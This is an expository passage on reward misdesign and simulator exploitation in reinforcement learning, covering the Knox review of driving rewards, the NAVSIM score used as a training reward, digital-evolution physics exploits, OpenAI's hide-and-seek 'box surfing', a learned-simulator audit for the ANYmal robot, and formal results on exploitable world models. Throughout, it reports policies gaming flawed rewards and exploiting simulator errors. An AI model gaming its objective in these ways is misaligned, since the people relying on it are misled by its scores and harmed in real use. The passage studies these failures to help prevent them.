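Such measurements exist for driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous cars, including all those they had found in leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals. The review is now dated, and these academic rewards never showed what companies used. It is still useful because it tests the rewards themselves, whatever algorithm maximizes them.

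The rewards in 13 of the 19 publications clearly included shaping, and those in another 2 arguably did. Some encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane, overtake, or steer straight. One penalized changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver or pedestrian. Among the papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one discussed an undesirable effect of its shaping. The car's designers reported that it did not take the best line round the track, partly because it always tried to stay in the centre, as its reward encouraged.

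Knox and colleagues then compared two cases. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They could calculate both scores for 9 of the reward functions, and 7 of those scored the crash higher.

The other two put the drives in the right order, but a reward needs to do more than that. Every real journey carries some risk, so a reward also has to set how much risk is worth taking. Knox and colleagues measured this with an *indifference point*. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which setting off scores the same on average as staying parked:

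G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total score of a drive. They then converted p into kilometres per crash.

A simple reward, invented here for illustration, shows how the conversion works. Let the car earn 1 point per kilometre and lose C points for a crash. On a trip of L kilometres, success scores L, a crash halfway scores L/2 − C, and staying parked scores 0. Putting these values into the equation gives

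p/(1 − p) = C/L − 1/2,

which is the number of successful trips per crash at the indifference point. Each successful trip covers L kilometres and the crashed one covers L/2, so the distance driven per crash is

L × (C/L − 1/2) + L/2 = C kilometres.

The length of the trip cancels out. With a penalty of 100 points, driving scores better than parking as long as the car crashes less than once per 100 kilometres. Setting that limit at one crash per 10 million kilometres would require a penalty of 10 million points. The first comparison does not reveal this because it ranks the outcomes correctly. On a 10-kilometre trip with a 100-point penalty, the crash scores −95 and the parked car 0. Yet the same reward favours setting off even if about one trip in ten ends in a crash.

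Even under the strictest of the 9 published rewards, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States would have scored higher by driving than by not driving. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate roughly, by multiplying the crash risk of that age group by 37, but the factor of 2,000 is so large that the comparison would hold even if the estimate were far off. One of the 9 rewards was for a racing video game, to which road safety standards hardly apply.

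Under every version of the simple reward above, a car that crashes less scores more if it covers the same distance, so a low penalty does not by itself make a policy reckless. The size of the penalty starts to matter when driving more safely means covering less distance, for example when the car has to choose between waiting at a blind junction and pulling out. The reward then determines how many extra kilometres make up for a crash, and a policy that maximizes it will take any risk that gains enough distance to outweigh the expected penalty.

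A standard objection to the test is that if the penalty is very heavy, a beginner that crashes all the time may correctly learn not to drive, and then never gather the experience it needs to improve. With a penalty of 10 million points and a crash every kilometre, driving loses about 10 million points per kilometre, while parking loses none. Knox and colleagues accept that training can get stuck in this way, but they regard it as a training problem, not a reason to define good driving differently. A penalty set low to help a beginner becomes too low once the policy can drive well, so a designer could start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the policy improves.

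They also object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", which they say "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly maximizing a flawed objective. They prefer to talk about loopholes that a policy can learn. The objection is fair, since the boat in CoastRunners broke no rule it was given, but the older terms are still in use.

Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loophole in the driving research they reviewed. They suspect that designers had already removed the obvious ones by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had trained a policy, watched it, adjusted the reward and repeated this until they were satisfied with the driving. This removes exploits that appear during the tests, but it also fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. Designers then probably train for longer with the final reward than they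 did while adjusting it. In the search model above, a search of a million tries misses a one-in-a-million exploit 37 percent of the time, so a reward could well pass a test of that length by luck. A search of ten million tries almost always finds the exploit.

### A benchmark score used as a reward

A more recent example is the score of NAVSIM, a public benchmark for driving software that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced. NAVSIM consists of short scenes from recordings of real traffic, about 103,000 for training and 12,000 for testing. The software, or *planner*, receives the sensor data from the start of a scene and commits itself to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along this path while all other road users do what they did in the recording. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), named after an earlier planner that used the same formula to choose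 its path:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

Each part lies between 0 and 1:

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collisions) | 0 after a collision with a road user for which the car is at fault, 0.5 after one with a static object such as a traffic cone, otherwise 1 |
| DAC (drivable area compliance) | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
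| EP (ego progress) | Distance along the route, relative to what a rule-based reference planner achieved |
| TTC (time to collision) | 0 if the car would soon cause a collision by holding its speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
| C (comfort) | 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within set limits, otherwise 0 |

The score was meant for comparing finished planners, but researchers soon started to train on it. The winner of the first NAVSIM contest, in 2024, learned to predict the subscores of possible paths and used these predictions to choose among them. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculated the PDMS of every path in a fixed list and trained a policy towards paths that scored well and resembled human driving. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, with rewards from the NAVSIM simulator for safety, staying on the road,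 efficiency and comfort. The formula is also still used for evaluation. *ReactDrive* (November 2026) reports results with the default weights.

The search can be very large. *FlowR2A* (2026) simulated 8,192 paths in every training scene, or about 840 million scored paths in total, which took around a day on 32 machines. A one-in-a-million exploit would turn up hundreds of times in a random sample of that size. However, those 8,192 paths came from clustering 700,000 paths in an existing driving dataset, so they were unlikely to include anything very strange. Lian and colleagues' method searches more widely because it is designed to explore manoeuvres that the recorded human driver did not make.

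Knox and colleagues' test is easy to apply to this formula, although the following calculation is not theirs and does not come from NAVSIM's designers. A car that stands still throughout a scene makes no progress but can earn full marks for everything else, so it scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.58. A crash with another road user scores 0 and a perfect drive scores 1. The order is right, since waiting beats crashing. If a drive ends in a crash with probability r and is otherwise perfect, its average score is 1 − r, which is higher than the score for waiting as long as

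r < 1 − 7/12 = 5/12, or about 42 percent.

A scene lasts four seconds, so a car that drove at exactly this risk in one scene after another would crash about every ten seconds. No researcher would accept such a planner. The 42 percent shows how lightly the formula weighs a crash against a lack of progress, and it depends on several assumptions that do not always hold under NAVSIM's rules:

| Assumption | Average score for waiting | Highest risk at which driving still scores better |
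|---|---|---|
| Waiting makes no progress, and a drive is either perfect or ends in a crash with a road user | 0.58 | 42 percent |
| A successful drive scores 0.948, the average for human drivers | 0.58 | 38 percent |
| The car is moving at first and covers a fifth of the reference distance as it stops | 0.67 | 33 percent |
| The crash is with a static object | 0.58 | up to 59 percent |
| Half of the drives without a crash are near misses (TTC = 0) | 0.58 | 26 percent |
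| All of the drives without a crash are near misses | 0.58 | 0 percent |
| The reference planner hardly moves either | 1.00 | 0 percent |

The first assumption partly holds. NAVSIM does not count collisions against a stationary car, and its time-to-collision check skips a stopped car, so a car that waits on the road gets full marks for both. But most cars are already moving when a scene begins and have to brake first. Hard braking should lower the comfort score, but *FlowR2A* notes that the comfort check in NAVSIM's first version has a known flaw and passes almost every path.

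Under the rule about the reference planner, a car that stays put receives full marks for progress if that planner could find only a few metres of safe progress. This should prevent a penalty for waiting in many scenes where the road ahead is blocked. It does not help when moving on turned out to be safe but the planner under test could not have known this. Such scenes are probably common in the test set, because NAVSIM's designers filtered out most scenes in which the recorded car hardly moved.

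A drive that makes perfect progress but comes too close to another car scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, the same as standing still. The planner therefore gains nothing by attempting a risky manoeuvre that would be a near miss even if it succeeded. The 42 percent applies to hidden risks, where the drive either goes smoothly or ends in a crash. The outcome of a given path is fixed in any one recording, so the risk lies in what the planner cannot tell from its sensors at the start. *FlowR2A* reports one such failure, a collision with a vehicle that came into view only partway through the path.

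Researchers who train on the score often change it, so the 42 percent does not apply directly to their methods. Shang and colleagues use the logarithm of the PDMS, which falls without limit as the score approaches 0, so crashing paths get no weight in what the policy learns to imitate. The reward in *FlowR2A* counts progress only on paths without collisions or near misses. Both changes make a path less attractive in scenes where the simulator has already found it unsafe. They do less about hidden risks, because the faster path still scores higher in scenes where the gamble succeeded.

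Results from trained planners suggest that the trade-off between progress and safety has a modest effect. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), the best version of a camera-based planner scored 94.6 out of 100, while the human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8. The humans had no at-fault collisions and lost nearly all their points on progress. The planner scored slightly above 99 for collisions and for staying on the road, so it must have made more progress than the humans to come so close to their total. On average, the formula gives the two ways of driving nearly equal scores, although few passengers would consider them equal.

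*FlowR2A* gives more direct evidence. Its planner proposes many paths and picks one using weights that its designers can change without retraining. When they tripled the weight on time to collision, that subscore rose from 96.0 to 97.1, and the subscores for collisions and staying on the road also rose slightly. Progress fell from 90.1 to 88.0, and the official score fell from 92.8 to 92.6, so the safer setting ranked lower on the benchmark. The differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them, and *FlowR2A* attributes the planner's remaining failures mainly to limits in its perception and poor choices among its proposals. Those are shortfalls in function, which better training could reduce. These results do not suggest that a planner has learned to take risks anywhere near 42 percent.

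Maximizing the score can also improve driving without any loss of safety. When Lian and colleagues used their method to adjust the recorded human drives, the average score rose from 94.7 to 95.5 and progress rose from 87.4 to 89.6, while the safety subscores stayed at 100. If the recorded drivers had been needlessly slow, a good reward should produce this change.

### What the score leaves out

The weights are not the only source of gaps, because the first version of the PDMS also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65.1 percent of the test scenes contain traffic lights or signs. The gap matters in fewer scenes than that, since in many of these the light will be green or the sign irrelevant. Where it does matter, the score can favour the wrong behaviour. A car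 that runs a red light at an empty junction can score 1, while a car that stops scores about 0.58 unless the reference planner also stopped.

NAVSIM's rules on fault leave another gap, because a collision does not count as the car's fault when another vehicle hits it from behind. The score therefore depends little on what happens behind the car. A planner could in principle change lanes just in front of a faster vehicle and lose no points for the collision, as long as the car was fully in the new lane before impact. The rule makes sense in a simulator where other drivers cannot react, because a real driver might have braked. But when the rule is part of a reward, it gives the planner less reason to check behind the car before changing lanes.

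Version 2 of NAVSIM closes some of these gaps. It multiplies the score by two more factors, which fall to 0 if the car runs a red light or drives too far in the wrong direction, and adds terms for keeping to the lane and for driving consistently from one scene to the next. A stationary car with full marks for everything except progress now scores 11/16, or about 0.69, so the highest acceptable risk in the simple case falls from 42 to about 31 percent. But to avoid penalizing failures that the scene made unavoidable, the new version also gives a planner full marks on any subscore where the human driver in the recording failed. Lian and colleagues found a recording from Las Vegas in which the human driver turned left against the traffic light, so a planner that did the same there would lose no marks for running the light.

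It would be unfair to blame NAVSIM's designers for all this, because they built and tested it as a benchmark. They compared the PDMS with the results of a longer simulation for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners, on a separate set of 396 scenarios. The PDMS predicted those results better than the older method, which measures a path's distance from the human one. They also listed its weaknesses, including the missing traffic rules and the collisions from behind, and recommended testing planners in other simulators too. *S2Planner* (2026) also cautions that the score measures a single four-second path, not how a planner copes over a longer drive with traffic that reacts to it.

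A good benchmark for finished planners can still be a poor reward for training new ones. When the designers gave progress, time to collision and comfort equal weight, the top three entries in the 2024 contest kept their places, which is reassuring for a ranking of existing planners. But the same change lowers the highest acceptable risk in the simple case from 42 to 33 percent, which makes no difference to a finished planner but could alter what a new one learns. The learned planners used to measure the correlation with longer simulations were of designs older than the score, so the correlation cannot show whether a high PDMS would still go with good driving once planners were trained to earn one.

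## When the policy exploits the simulator

A reward can describe exactly what the designers want and still mislead training, because training usually applies it to events in a simulator. Suppose a robot should cross a room as fast as possible, and the designers reward exactly that. If an error in the simulated physics lets the robot shoot across the room whenever it twitches a leg, training will reinforce the twitch. This is *model exploitation*, which means scoring well in a simulator by behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. ("Model" here refers to the simulator's rules for how the world responds to an action, not to the policy.)

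Krakovna and colleagues treat model exploitation as a kind of specification gaming because they count the training environment as part of the task specification. But it usually differs from other kinds in what happens after training. A policy that depends on an error in simulated physics loses its advantage once it controls a real machine, whereas the boat in CoastRunners would go on collecting points for as long as it kept racing.

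### Errors in hand-written physics

Researchers in digital evolution ran into this problem in the 1990s. Their programs copy a population of candidate designs with small random changes, keep the ones that score best, and repeat. The method differs from reinforcement learning, but it also searches widely for a high score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who saw such searches produce unexpected results.

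Karl Sims tried to breed virtual creatures, made of connected blocks, that could swim. His simulator advanced time in small steps using the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but add up for fast ones. Some creatures gained energy from these errors by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

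The size of such an effect is easy to calculate for a simpler object, a weight on a frictionless spring. If the weight swings f times a second and each time step lasts h seconds, the Euler method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + (2πfh)².

When the simulator advances in steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4 percent in energy every second, while one that swings ten times a second ends each second with about 50 times the energy it had at the start. Someone who tested the simulator on slow movements would find little wrong with it, but a search for speed favours fast movements, where the simulated physics is least accurate.

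Lehman and colleagues describe several similar cases:

| Task in the simulator | Error in the simulator | How the search used it |
|---|---|---|
| Jump high (Sims's creatures) | A faulty response when corners of two body parts touched in a certain way | Creatures knocked their own corners together and flew into the air |
| Move across the ground (soft robots) | Longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, so that a cell could sink into the ground before the program noticed | Creatures shrank to a few cells and drifted along on the upward push that corrected each overlap |
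| Stop a landing aircraft smoothly | Forces too large for the computer's number format rolled over to zero | The brakes applied an enormous force, which the program sometimes counted as none |
| Get past a wall (robots in a video game) | A little-known bug in the game engine | The robots learned a wiggle that carried them up the wall |

The aircraft case comes closest to a real hazard. In 1997 Feldt, one of the contributors, was looking for software that would stop an aircraft quickly on a carrier deck without overstressing the aircraft or the pilot. Rewarding low force was sensible because low force means low stress, but on a real ship the winning software would have braked hard enough to endanger the people it was supposed to protect. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once.

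Some surprises in these experiments came from the reward rather than from wrong physics. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would also fall over, so the reward was at fault. The distinction is harder to draw when the physics model also provides the score. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring them with the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched their model, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

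Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories cannot be used to estimate how often a search exploits its simulator. In writing about an experiment with simulated hide-and-seek, OpenAI reported that such exploitation happens quite often.

The walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground comes from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by Code Bullet. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a simulator bug but do not identify it. An error in friction or ground contact seems the most likely cause, since the robot was lying on its side with little to push it along. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is a "failure of abstraction", because the designers had made an incorrect assumption about the simulated physics, perhaps without noticing. Designers can make the same mistake about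 the real world. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a program that manages road traffic, which might discover a software flaw in the routing equipment that the program's designers had assumed did not exist.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows how late an exploit can appear. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes two teams trained by *self-play*, in which copies of a policy play against each other. The hiders earned 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite score. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena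 and lock them there. These strategies did not depend on errors in the simulator's physics, since a real ramp would also get a seeker over a wall.

Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after a total of 380 million games, the seekers began to "surf". A seeker climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box, held on to it and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the designers had let each player apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because pushing themselves forward pushes the crate backward. The reward was correct, since seekers are supposed to find hiders.

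In response, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building, which countered the tactic but left the physics error in place. A team that had stopped training at 300 million games would have had little reason to suspect the movement rule.

### Simulators learned from data

A programmer can usually correct a hand-written simulator once someone notices the exploit. A learned simulator, or *world model*, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what will happen next, and its errors are harder to list. Its predictions may be good in situations like the recorded ones, but elsewhere they are little better than guesses, and some of those guesses will favour the policy.

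Ha and Schmidhuber demonstrated this in *World Models* (2018). They recorded play in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, and trained one network to compress each image into a short list of numbers. A second network learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die in the next frame. They then trained a small policy entirely inside these predictions and moved it to the actual game, which was also a program, but one whose rules people had written.

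The policy scored highly inside the world model, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Ha and Schmidhuber's own warning that the agent can easily find an "adversarial policy" that fools the learned model and fails in the game, usually because it moves into situations unlike the training data. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), they reported that more randomness in the predictions made the model's flaws harder to exploit. Policies that did well under more randomness also tended to do better in the normal setting. A plausible reason is that a trick that relies on one particular wrong prediction stops working when the prediction varies.

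### A robot dog whose simulator had never seen a fall

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) provides a more detailed case. It examines the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. The simulator's main network takes the last 32 states of the robot's body and the commands sent to its joints, and predicts the next state 50 times per simulated second. A second network predicts which feet touch the ground and whether the episode has ended, so a fall occurs in the simulator only when this network predicts one.

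Singh never used a real robot. The recordings came from a conventional physics simulator, and "physics" in the audit's results means another conventional simulator, which Singh built by hand with the physics engine MuJoCo. Singh checked this second simulator by running a walking policy that the system's original authors had released, which fell in 1 of 80 episodes.

The public recordings contain 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds, of trotting on flat ground. The robot never falls in them. Singh rebuilt the system's network, trained three copies on the recordings, trained a policy inside each copy, and then ran all three policies in MuJoCo. For comparison, Singh also trained a policy inside the original team's released simulator, which had learned from other data.

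| | Released simulator | Three rebuilt simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the policy inside its own simulator | 2.07 | 3.79, 3.95 and 5.13 |
| Episodes in MuJoCo that ended in a fall | 10 percent | All 80 for each policy |
| Falls in MuJoCo that the simulator predicted when given the true motion beforehand | 0 of 8 | 0 to 12 percent |
| Distance of the policy's imagined motion from the training data, relative to that of the original authors' policy | 1.9 times | 6.6 to 7.9 times |

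In the rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 episodes (0.2 percent) ended in a fall. The policies had learned to move in ways that almost never led to a fall in those simulators but did every time in MuJoCo. Singh calls this "model exploitation in a concrete form".

Singh's explanation is that a network does not learn what failure looks like from a recording of flawless walking. This is probably only part of the answer. The released simulator also failed to predict all eight of its own policy's falls, yet that policy stayed upright in nine out of ten episodes. A simulator that cannot predict falls may do little harm if the policy stays close to motions that are actually safe. The policies from the rebuilt simulators had moved much further from such motions.

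The search may not explain everything. Only 12.8 percent of the walking speeds and turning rates commanded in training were close to any in the recordings, so the policies had to go beyond the recorded data to some extent. The scores in the first row are also not strictly comparable. The released simulator has five output layers, or *heads*, that make separate predictions, and training subtracts a penalty from the reward when they disagree. The rebuilt simulators had a single head and so no such penalty, which may account for part of their higher scores.

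Singh then used the same recordings to rebuild the simulator with five heads. The new simulator no longer predicted that the robot could hardly fall, but it erred in the opposite direction, predicting a fall in every imagined episode by about the seventeenth step, a third of a second after the start. Training in it did not produce a robot that walked. One policy stood still in MuJoCo without falling, instead of walking at the commanded speed, and another fell in every episode.

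A later attempt with far more data failed partly through reward hacking. Singh generated 6 million steps of motion in MuJoCo, many of them noisy or random, and trained a five-head simulator on them. Over 2,000 policy updates, the average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to 1, because the penalty for disagreement among the heads outweighed anything the policy could earn by walking. To use invented numbers, if walking earns 1 point per step and the penalty takes away 1.5, an episode of 100 steps scores −50 and an episode of one step scores −0.5. The penalty, which was added to discourage model exploitation, had made ending the episode at once the best strategy. Singh attributes part of the failure to using the wrong scales for some measurements and training the simulator too little.

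One independent researcher did the audit, and nobody has reproduced it. Singh's computer also limited every policy in the first comparison to 500 updates, so even the better ones were far from fully trained. But the policy from the released simulator had the same number of updates, so short training alone does not explain why the other three fell every time.

### Ordinary error and error that a policy seeks out

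Every simulator makes errors, and much of that error is unrelated to exploitation. Singh measured this error by feeding recorded joint commands into the simulators and comparing the predicted motion with the recorded motion. Over two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres, the predicted position was off by 0.51 metres in a simulator trained on chains of its own predictions and by 0.84 metres in one trained only to predict one step at a time. The commands came from a policy that had not been trained in either simulator, so it had not learned to exploit their errors.

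Ordinary prediction error in a simulator can be large without making a policy fail. When Singh replayed recorded commands in the MuJoCo model, the model's predictions after 100 steps were off by an average of 1.04 standardized units. Assuming that the robot's state never changed would have given an error of 0.69. The original policy still walked in that model in 79 of 80 episodes, though it had never trained there. Rebuilt networks had an error of only about 0.25 on the same measure, yet the policies trained inside such networks fell.

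Searching can turn errors that cancel out on average into errors that favour the chosen policy. Suppose, for illustration, that all policies are equally good, and that a simulator scores each one with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, picking the policy with the highest score gives the following result:

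| Policies tried | Average overestimate for the one with the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | about 15 points |
| 1,000 | about 32 points |
| 1,000,000 | about 49 points |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row. Real errors are not independent, and a policy that learns step by step can move towards the regions where the simulator most overestimates performance, as well as select candidates that scored well by chance. The table is therefore only a rough guide to how search and error combine.

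Better average predictions do not necessarily help either. In the audit's final experiment, Singh adjusted copies of the released simulator to fit MuJoCo data and tested policies from 18 of them. All 18 predicted MuJoCo's motion better than the original, at one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced mostly failing policies. Singh does not know why, and the planned statistical tests were inconclusive, so it would be wrong to count all 13 as exploitation. But the result suggests that a simulator's accuracy on recorded motion is a poor guide to which policies will do well in it.

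### When a simulator ranks policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the ranking of policies the basis of a formal definition. A *transition model* T gives the probability of each next situation after each action. Write J_T(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns if the world follows T. Two transition models T and T′ are *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

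J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is the real world and T′ is the simulator, π is better in reality but π′ scores higher in training. This definition has the same form as Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards, except that the world changes instead of the reward.

The reward totals in this theory are *discounted*, which means that a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. The *effective horizon*, h = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count toward the policy's score. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

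A construction in one of the paper's proofs works well as a story about a robot with two gaits. The robot earns 1 point per step while it is upright and nothing after a fall. In reality the careful gait never leads to a fall, while the loose gait leads to one with probability δ at each step. The simulator has the two gaits the wrong way round. In reality, then, the careful gait earns h points and the loose gait earns

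h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

Suppose δ is 1 percent. Over an effective horizon of 10 steps, the loose gait really earns about 9.2 points and the careful one 10, so the robot loses little by choosing the wrong one. Over a horizon of 100 steps, they earn about 50 and 100, so the same simulator error per step loses the robot half of what it could have earned.

The paper proves a counterpart to the theorem about rewards on open sets. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two transition models that rank its policies differently are exploitable, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds even for the set of nearly optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues' proof for rewards does not carry over, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards but depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way, since changing a probability at an early step affects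 every situation that follows.

Every case of model exploitation can also be rewritten as reward hacking. The proof takes the visit counts of the two policies in the real world and defines a new reward equal to the counts for π′ minus those for π. This reward favors whatever π′ does more often, so it ranks π′ above π, while the correct reward ranks them the other way. It would reward the robot for steps in the loose gait and time lying on the ground, and penalize it for steps in the careful gait. No designer would write such a reward, and nobody could calculate it without already knowing which two policies the simulator had reversed. The proof links the two theories, but it does not mean that a better reward formula would have repaired the simulator.

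Reward hacking cannot always be redescribed as exploiting a simulator. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and its owner wants it to press the right one, but the proxy gives points for pressing the left one. The rewards are hackable because always pressing left scores highest on the proxy and lowest on the owner's reward. No simulator error could produce this reversal under either reward, because the points depend only on which button is pressed. Reward hacking is therefore the broader category in this theory, and some of it would remain even in a perfect simulator.

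For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues showed that there is always a safe proxy reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that transition models have no such guarantee. Its counterexample has two situations, each with one right action that earns a point, and three policies. One policy always acts rightly, one always acts wrongly, and one acts rightly only in the first situation. Whatever a transition model predicts about how one situation leads to the other, the first policy ranks highest, the second lowest and the third between them. No transition model can therefore be safe while ranking the policies differently from the real environment.

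No simulator could mislead anyone about the three policies in this counterexample, so the counterexample itself is harmless. It rules out a general assurance but does not show that finite sets are always dangerous. The example of the two gaits shows that a finite set can be dangerous, because the set contains only two policies and the simulator still ranks them incorrectly. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee safety for a finite set.

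### How far ahead a wrong simulator can be trusted

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a weaker kind of safety. Two transition models are *ε-exploitable* if each prefers a different policy of some pair by more than ε points. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ now be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome or group of outcomes, in any situation and after any action. The models cannot be ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

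H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The paper calls H the *safe horizon*. If the designers will tolerate a reversal worth one step's full reward, so that ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Largest error in the simulator's probabilities (δ) | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | about 4 steps |
| 1 percent | 11 steps |
| 0.1 percent | about 33 steps |
| 0.01 percent | 101 steps |

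Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate therefore lets the designers look only about ten times as far ahead. No formula using only these two numbers can give a tighter bound, because the robot with two gaits reaches this one exactly. Most simulators will do better than the worst case. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective horizon of 10 steps, the bound allowed a reversal of up to 8.79 points, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66.

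The guarantee would be of little use for a simulator like Singh's. The theory assumes a finite number of situations, whereas a robot's joints can take any angle within their range, but the formula still shows the difficulty. Because δ is the largest error anywhere, it can be large even when the average error on recorded walking is low. If the simulator predicts almost no chance of a fall from a position where the robot is nearly certain to fall, δ is close to 1. The safe horizon for ε = 1 is then about two steps, or 0.04 seconds of the robot's motion.

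### An exploit that looks like incompetence

The three failed policies were bad at walking in the MuJoCo episodes. In SOTIF's terms, it is natural to call their falls a performance insufficiency, since the robot could not do what its designers had correctly specified. But the MuJoCo episodes alone don't show that the policies had scored well at the task as their own simulators presented it, or that the insufficient function was caused by excess optimization during training.

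Unlike the boat in the lagoon, a policy that has exploited its simulator scores poorly even on the reward it was trained on once the physics is correct. The failed ANYmal policies fell over and then earned little of the reward for walking at the commanded speed, although no one had changed the reward.

A weakness normally leads to harm when something in the surroundings triggers it. When a policy has learned to rely on a simulator's error, its own behavior can be the trigger. The rebuilt policies fell on flat ground in every episode, without ice, obstacles or unusual commands. An engineer who estimated the risk of falling from how often the robot meets difficult terrain would therefore misjudge it.

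A policy can fail without exploiting its simulator if the simulated friction is slightly wrong. The robot may slip occasionally because it never practised on the real surface, and measuring the friction correctly would fix this. In an exploit, the policy has learned to rely on the simulator's error, as a car would if it learned to take bends at speeds possible only in simulation. Such a policy may lack the ordinary skill for the task because it never needed that skill during training.

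## A driving policy that shows both kinds of failure

A driving policy can lack the ability to handle one situation and exploit a gap in its reward in another. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe such a case in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained driving policies at the University of Tartu in Estonia, hoping eventually to use one in a real car in the city. The policies did worse than an earlier system on standard tests, so the researchers watched recordings of 227 traffic violations to find out why. Some violations came from a lack of ability and some from gaming the reward, but the largest group fits neither category well.

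### How the policies learned to drive

The training world was a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode lasted 20 to 40 seconds and took place in a 200-by-200-metre square with 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses. Training used self-play, so one policy drove all 32. The simulator also included up to 48 stationary vehicles, and pedestrians who followed fixed paths regardless of traffic. The policy received the exact positions and speeds of nearby objects instead of camera images, so the study cannot show perception failures like that of the lane-keeping camera in low sun.

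The reward had these main parts:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the next waypoint on the route | 0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the edge of the road | down to −1, plus a tenth of that for each metre per second of speed |
| Touching the stop line of a red traffic light | down to −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering at more than 3 m/s² | down to −0.01 per step of 0.1 seconds |
| Driving against the direction of the lane | down to about −0.025 per step |
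| Keeping to the lane and moving forward | less than 0.001 per step |

Most of the penalties varied from driver to driver. At the start of an episode, the simulator drew a random weight for each penalty and gave it to the policy as an input, so some drivers were penalized heavily for crashing and others hardly at all. The roads therefore had both cautious and reckless drivers. For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set all the weights to their maximum.

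They trained two small neural networks with about 600,000 parameters each. The first, called Deep Sets, condenses each group of objects into a summary and has a memory of earlier moments. The second, a Transformer, compares all the objects with one another but uses only information from the present moment. Both trained for 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor. In that time, Deep Sets collected 630 years of driving experience and the slower Transformer collected 57.

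Sisask and colleagues modelled their work on Gigaflow, an Apple system that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Gigaflow had about ten times as many parameters as the networks Sisask and colleagues trained, and it learned from some 9,500 years of driving. It averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in its own simulated traffic. Sisask and colleagues compared their networks with it mainly in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator with its own traffic and its own rules for counting violations.

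### Impossible cornering and unfamiliar steering

In early experiments, the cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage. This was model exploitation, since the cars reached their waypoints sooner only because the simulator did not limit the grip of their tyres. A real car can hold a bend of radius r only up to a speed of about

√(μgr),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures grip. On a bend with a radius of 10 metres, this gives 30 km/h for μ = 0.7 and 41 km/h for μ = 1.3.

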